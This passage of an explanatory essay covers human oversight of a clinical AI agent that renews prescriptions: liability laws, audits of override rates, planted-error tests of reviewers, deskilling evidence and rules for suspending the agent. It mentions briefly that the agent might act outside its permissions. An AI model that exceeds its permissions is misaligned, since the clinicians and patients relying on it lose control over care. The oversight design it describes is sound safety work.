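Some states now require a person to make such decisions. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review any denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, whether an algorithm or a colleague. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity.

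These laws make it harder to defend signing a batch of unread files, but they set no minimum time for a review. To enforce them, a regulator will probably need the insurer's timing records. The laws also cover only denials, since a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money and does the patient less harm. A clinic shouldn't limit review to denials for prescriptions, where a wrong approval can be more dangerous than a wrong denial.

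### Who answers under Utah's agreement

For Utah's renewal pilot, the agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed with Doctronic in October 2025 makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. Patients who are harmed keep their legal remedies against the company. Doctronic must also cover claims against the policy office and the licensing division that arise from its work under the agreement.

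The licensing division agreed not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. It is less clear whether the agreement covers a physician who reviews the case before approving it, since she does more than serve as the named prescriber.

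The test supports part of this arrangement. Once the AI sends renewals without prior review, the named physician lacks both the information and the time to stop a particular mistake, so disciplining her for it would make her a moral crumple zone. But the waiver weakens the argument for naming her. The policy office says that licensing standards for clinicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to enforce some of them. It also says that a physician approves every refill, either directly or through a protocol set for the AI. In the second case, whoever wrote the protocol made the real decision and should answer for it.

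The rules on compensation are also unclear. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reported in March that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. TechTarget quotes Mello as saying that the contract is murky about injuries caused by prescribing errors. The policy office now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. The October 2025 agreement contains neither requirement, although it lets the office impose further safeguards. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance, which holds the AI to the same standard as a physician.

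The office can stop the whole service by ending the agreement at any time and for any reason. The medical licensing board, which has the most clinical expertise, could only ask for a suspension. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused the request and reminded the board that its role is advisory.

### Recording responsibility on the graph

Before anything goes wrong, a clinic can record in its workflow graph who controls four conditions for each human node: the person's information, time, competence and authority. It can also record who will explain an error to the patient and who is expected to pay. If nobody controls one of the four conditions, the clinic should fix that before it relies on the person as a safeguard.

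| Party | Controls | Should answer for | Can stop | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Her decision on each order | How she used the information and time she had | One order | What the screen showed, what she opened and what she changed |
| Clinic or hospital | Staffing, training, permissions and choice of software | Whether she could do a proper review | The service at that site | Time allowed per case, results of tests with planted errors, and who accepted the remaining risk |
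| Developer | The agent, its summaries and its updates | Faults in these, and failure to warn about them | A faulty version, for all customers | Software version, known faults and when customers learned of them |
| Regulator | Conditions for permission to operate | Whether it checked the evidence and acted on warnings | The permission | Reports received and what it did about them |

Xie and colleagues found several proposals for secure logs that investigators could use to reconstruct what each agent did. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for a clinic that renews prescriptions, because a patient can take the wrong tablets for longer than six months before anyone notices.

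Eight seconds may be plenty for an experienced physician renewing a prescription for skin cream, so clinics should compare recorded review times with how long colleagues need for the same kind of case. If a clinic disciplined people for fast reviews, they would learn to leave the screen open. Timing records could also become evidence in a lawsuit, so clinicians should know what the clinic keeps and be able to add a note when they think conditions are unsafe.

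Such a note could change who is responsible in the potassium case. Suppose the physician had told the clinic three weeks earlier that summaries were omitting laboratory results, and the manager who read her message understood the risk and had the time and authority to switch the agent off. The physician still owes the patient an explanation, and she may have to say why she didn't open the chart. But the manager could have prevented the injury and should answer for leaving the agent running.

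## Checking the model against the workflow in use

The rates in a workflow model describe the agent, the patients and the physicians as they were when somebody measured them. Any of these can change, so the renewal clinic has to keep measuring the rates after the agent goes live.

Few published accounts of clinical AI describe how anyone does this. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) describes a review of deployments across 12 studies. Nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil does not identify the review, and overstates its finding by saying that monitoring after launch was entirely absent, since a hospital may audit its AI without mentioning this in a paper. With only 12 studies, up to about 22% of deployments could have such a mechanism even if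 no mention meant no oversight and the studies were a random sample.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence of how organisations monitor or retire clinical AI. Checks before launch seem more common. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 US healthcare leaders in mid-2026. Of the organisations that had deployed other companies' AI tools, 92% had evaluated them, though they meant different things by "validation".

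### Running the agent silently first

In a silent trial, the agent works on real requests but nobody treating the patients sees its proposals. *AI as an intervention* recommends such trials because they show how a model behaves in real conditions without affecting care. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists what to check, including missing data, delays, accuracy in subgroups and how often patients fall outside what the model can handle. The renewal agent might do well on complete records but badly at eight in the morning, before overnight blood results have loaded.

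Meanwhile, the physicians handle the same requests as usual, and two pharmacists judge both sets of answers. If the pharmacists find 50 wrong proposals in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for *e* runs from 3.8% to 6.5%. The trial can't estimate *c* or *f* because no physician responds to a proposal, but it does show how often physicians are wrong on their own. The clinic should keep that figure, since it will be much harder to measure once physicians are used to the agent.

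A silent agent may notice a dangerous prescription that the physician has missed. *Transforming sepsis management* warns that this sort of problem complicates informed consent for silent running. The clinic could ask a pharmacist outside the care team to read each day's most serious disagreements and ring the physician if a patient is in danger. The case would still count as a physician's error, so the trial would lose little.

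### What a low override rate means

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that clinicians reject or change. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists it among the things to monitor, and a clinic can calculate it from its logs. But a low rate can mean either that the AI is good or that nobody is checking its outputs. The two invented clinics below have the same override rate.

| | Good agent, careful review | Poor agent, little review |
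|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (*e*) | 1% | 8% |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 90% | 20% |
| False rejection rate (*f*) | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Overrides per 1,000 proposals | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong proposals approved per 1,000 | 1 | 64 |

Auditing only the overrides would make the second clinic look better than the first, because about 80% of its overrides correct a real error, compared with 45% at the first. The clinics also have to audit approvals. In a random sample of 200, auditors would expect to find about 13 wrong approvals at the second clinic and probably none at the first.

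Suppose the renewal clinic also has 20 overrides and 980 approvals. Its auditors find that 15 of the overrides corrected an error and that 4 of 200 sampled approvals were wrong. At that rate, about 20 of the 980 approvals are wrong, so *e* is about 3.5%, *c* is 43% and *f* is 0.5%. The estimate of *c* is very rough because the confidence interval for 4 out of 200 runs from 0.8% to 5%, which puts *c* between 23% and 66%.

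Some organisations instead study cases where the clinician and the AI disagree, which takes less work. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* presents a checklist for the British health service, developed partly from a study of such disagreements between clinicians and a fracture-detection system. Disagreements are a good place to look for faults, but they leave out every error that the clinician and the AI share.

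The clinic should also record whether the physician opened the chart and how long each review took, excluding time when the screen was idle. Every proposal has a review time but only a few contain errors, so the clinic can detect a drop in review time within days, while a drop in *c* would take months to detect. Faster review may just reflect practice, so the clinic can check whether errors make her slow down by comparing the time she spent on proposals that auditors later judged wrong with the time she spent on similar correct ones.

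### Planting errors

Since real errors are rare, a clinic can learn more about *c* by planting some. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection. The X-ray machine's software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and a message afterwards shows whether the screener caught it. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommended pooling results to get a large enough sample for each screener, and using a large and representative set of images.

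Projected images test only the person at the screen. Similarly, planting errors in the renewal agent's proposals won't show whether the pharmacist would have stopped them. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so they don't show how well screeners read X-rays.

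A wrong prescription used as a test could harm a patient if someone acted on it. The clinic should therefore build its tests from invented patients or disguised copies of old requests, and the software should block the resulting orders whatever the physician decides. The software should also tell her that the request was a test as soon as she answers, in case she is about to call the patient or ask a nurse to change a dose. Tests should never go into a real patient's record, where another agent could copy the false information.

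Physicians should agree to the tests in advance and know what the clinic will do with the scores, but they shouldn't know which requests are tests. If physicians could lose their jobs over a low score, they would soon warn each other about the tests. Depending on local rules, the clinic may also need consent or ethical approval to reuse patients' old records. Twenty planted errors a month, at two minutes each, also take 40 minutes of a physician's time away from real patients.

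Suppose she catches 12 of the 20. The standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.11,

and 1.96 standard errors either side of 60% gives a range from 39% to 81%. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, gives 39% to 78%. If the agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 proposals, she could be missing anywhere from 11 to 31 of them.

A rule such as "act if she catches fewer than 10" would therefore often mislead the clinic. If her true catch rate is still 60%, she will score below 10 in about one test in eight, so monthly testing would produce more than one false alarm a year. If her rate has fallen to 40%, she will still score 10 or more about a quarter of the time. To distinguish 60% from 40% reliably, the clinic needs nearly 100 planted errors before the suspected change and as many after it. Pooling results from five physicians could supply 100 in a month, but the clinic wouldn't know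 which of them had changed.

Reviewers can also learn to recognise the tests. An unfamiliar patient or an unusually crude mistake may reveal a test, and the physician's score is then a poor measure of her ordinary work. The clinic can notice this more easily if it also plants correct proposals, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. If she opens the chart for nearly every planted request but for few real ones, she has probably worked out which are which. Even if she can't tell them apart, knowing about the tests may make her check everything more carefully. That is good for patients, but the measured *c* may then apply only while the tests continue.

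The planted errors may also be easier to catch than the agent's own. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, proposes a ratio for measuring this:

*ρ* = miss rate on the AI's own errors / miss rate on errors planted independently of the AI.

A ratio of 1 means that the checker's misses are unrelated to the AI's errors, and a higher ratio means that the two tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose half the clinic's requests are simple and half are complicated. The agent gets 1% of the simple ones and 9% of the complicated ones wrong, and the physician misses 20% of errors in simple requests and 60% in complicated ones. If the clinic plants errors evenly across the two kinds of request, she misses 40% of them. But 90% of the agent's own errors are in complicated requests, so she misses 56% of those, and *ρ* is 1.4. The test would give a *c* of 60%, when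 the true value is 44%. Modelling the planted errors on mistakes found in the audit of approvals would reduce the gap.

### How working with AI changes the clinician

The physician may also become worse at the job from doing it with AI. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, as part of a trial that turned the AI on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

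Before the AI was introduced, endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

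There are other possible explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?* points to changes over time, in the season and in the mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues report that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier endoscopists may have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Detection rates also fell the most at the centres where they had been highest, which could partly be regression to the mean.

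In colonoscopies with the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the AI was introduced, though that difference could be chance. If the endoscopists had only become worse at working alone, the AI should have made up for it. Something may have changed for all patients, or the endoscopists may also have been less attentive when the AI was on. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed the same, so it is unclear how much any loss would matter to patients.

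*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial found no decline in the share of colonoscopies that detected a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
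|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was the inexperienced group's improvement while the AI was on. For experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23% after the AI was removed, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although the endoscopists could have improved for other reasons over that time.

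Neither study repeats the Polish design. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. If so, the endoscopists may have lost concentration more than skill, which fits Budzyń and colleagues' guess that people who rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it. The renewing physician works with the agent every day, so her situation is closer to that of the Polish endoscopists.

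A new physician may never acquire the skill in the first place. Dr A renewed prescriptions for years before the agent arrived, so the clinic can compare her with her own results from the silent trial. A colleague who has only ever reviewed proposals has no such baseline, so the clinic must compare her with people who learned without AI. The Norwegian trial had no such comparison group. After adjustment for differences between patients, its inexperienced endoscopists were no better after using AI than before, despite well over a year of extra practice. The AI may have slowed their learning, but Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies anyway.

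Either problem would lower the catch rate. In Berger and colleagues' model of yes-or-no decisions, a clinician who resists 80% of wrong advice has a *c* of 64% if their chance of being right alone, *p*, is 80%, but 56% if *p* falls to 70%.

### Keeping skills in use

The evidence that regular work without AI prevents the loss of unaided skill is weak. The Polish endoscopists did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, and their unaided detection rate still fell. A simulator study of airline pilots, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014), is a little more encouraging. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but often had trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position. The results suggested that pilots who stayed mentally involved while the automation flew kept more of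 these thinking skills.

Another option is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that this and similar measures reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with showing them explanations. People liked the most effective designs least. The experiment didn't test whether these measures helped people keep their skills for longer. *Beyond Time Saved* recommends that clinicians who use AI scribes write their own brief version of about 1 in 20 notes before reading the AI's, but nobody seems to have tested whether this works.

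The renewal clinic could still adopt the 1-in-20 rule for measurement. With 240 requests a day, physicians would answer 12 before seeing the proposal. The clinic would learn how often they are right alone and how often they switch to a wrong answer after seeing the proposal. Reliably detecting a fall in *p* from 80% to 74% would take about 770 unaided answers in each period, or roughly three months' work. The clinic could then base its response on measured skill instead of on fears of deskilling, which are widespread. In a March 2026 survey reported in TechTarget's *Survey*, 74% of 355 clinicians expected deskilling to be among the greatest risks of relying too much on AI.

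### When to re-estimate, redesign or suspend

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, treats which measurements should trigger action as an open research question. The table below is therefore a starting point for the renewal clinic to adjust before launch, rather than during a dispute over a bad month's results.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| New agent version, group of drugs, screen or staffing level | Re-estimate the rates it could affect before relying on the model |
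| Override rate or review time moves beyond its normal variation | Re-estimate *e*, *c* and *f* from a fresh audit |
| Low score on planted errors | Repeat with a larger test; redesign if the result holds |
| Most missed errors depend on facts that are not on the screen | Redesign the screen |
| Typical review time is shorter than a proper check takes | Redesign the routing or add staff |
| Unaided accuracy falls below the silent-trial baseline | Redesign the work to include more unaided decisions, and measure again |
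| The audit shows more bad outcomes than physicians produced alone | Suspend the agent for those requests |
| A serious error whose cause could recur | Suspend the affected function until someone fixes the cause |
| The agent acts outside its permissions | Suspend the agent immediately |

Override counts can vary widely by chance. A clinic that averages 20 overrides per 1,000 proposals will usually see between 11 and 29, so a rise to 26 needs no other explanation. Serious errors need investigation before there are enough cases to be statistically convincing. If the agent doubles a dose of blood thinner because it misread a unit, waiting for more cases would put more patients at risk of bleeding.

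A suspension can cover only some of the agent's tasks. Kallur reports that, under the American Medical Association's framework, clinical authority should be "maintained through demonstrated performance". The clinic could therefore stop the agent from proposing blood thinners but still let it propose skin creams. Regulators may eventually act as well. According to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*, the UK medicines regulator has published recommendations that include continuous monitoring of AI products and the power to withdraw approval from those that stop working effectively.

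*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends writing a rollback plan in advance. If an update is faulty, the clinic may be able to return to the previous version. Otherwise the physicians have to handle the renewals themselves. If an unaided renewal takes four minutes, 240 requests a day need 16 hours of physician time instead of eight. A clinic that has cut staff since installing the agent may be unable to switch it off without leaving patients short of tablets. Running one ordinary day without the agent every few months would test the plan and give the physicians some practice.
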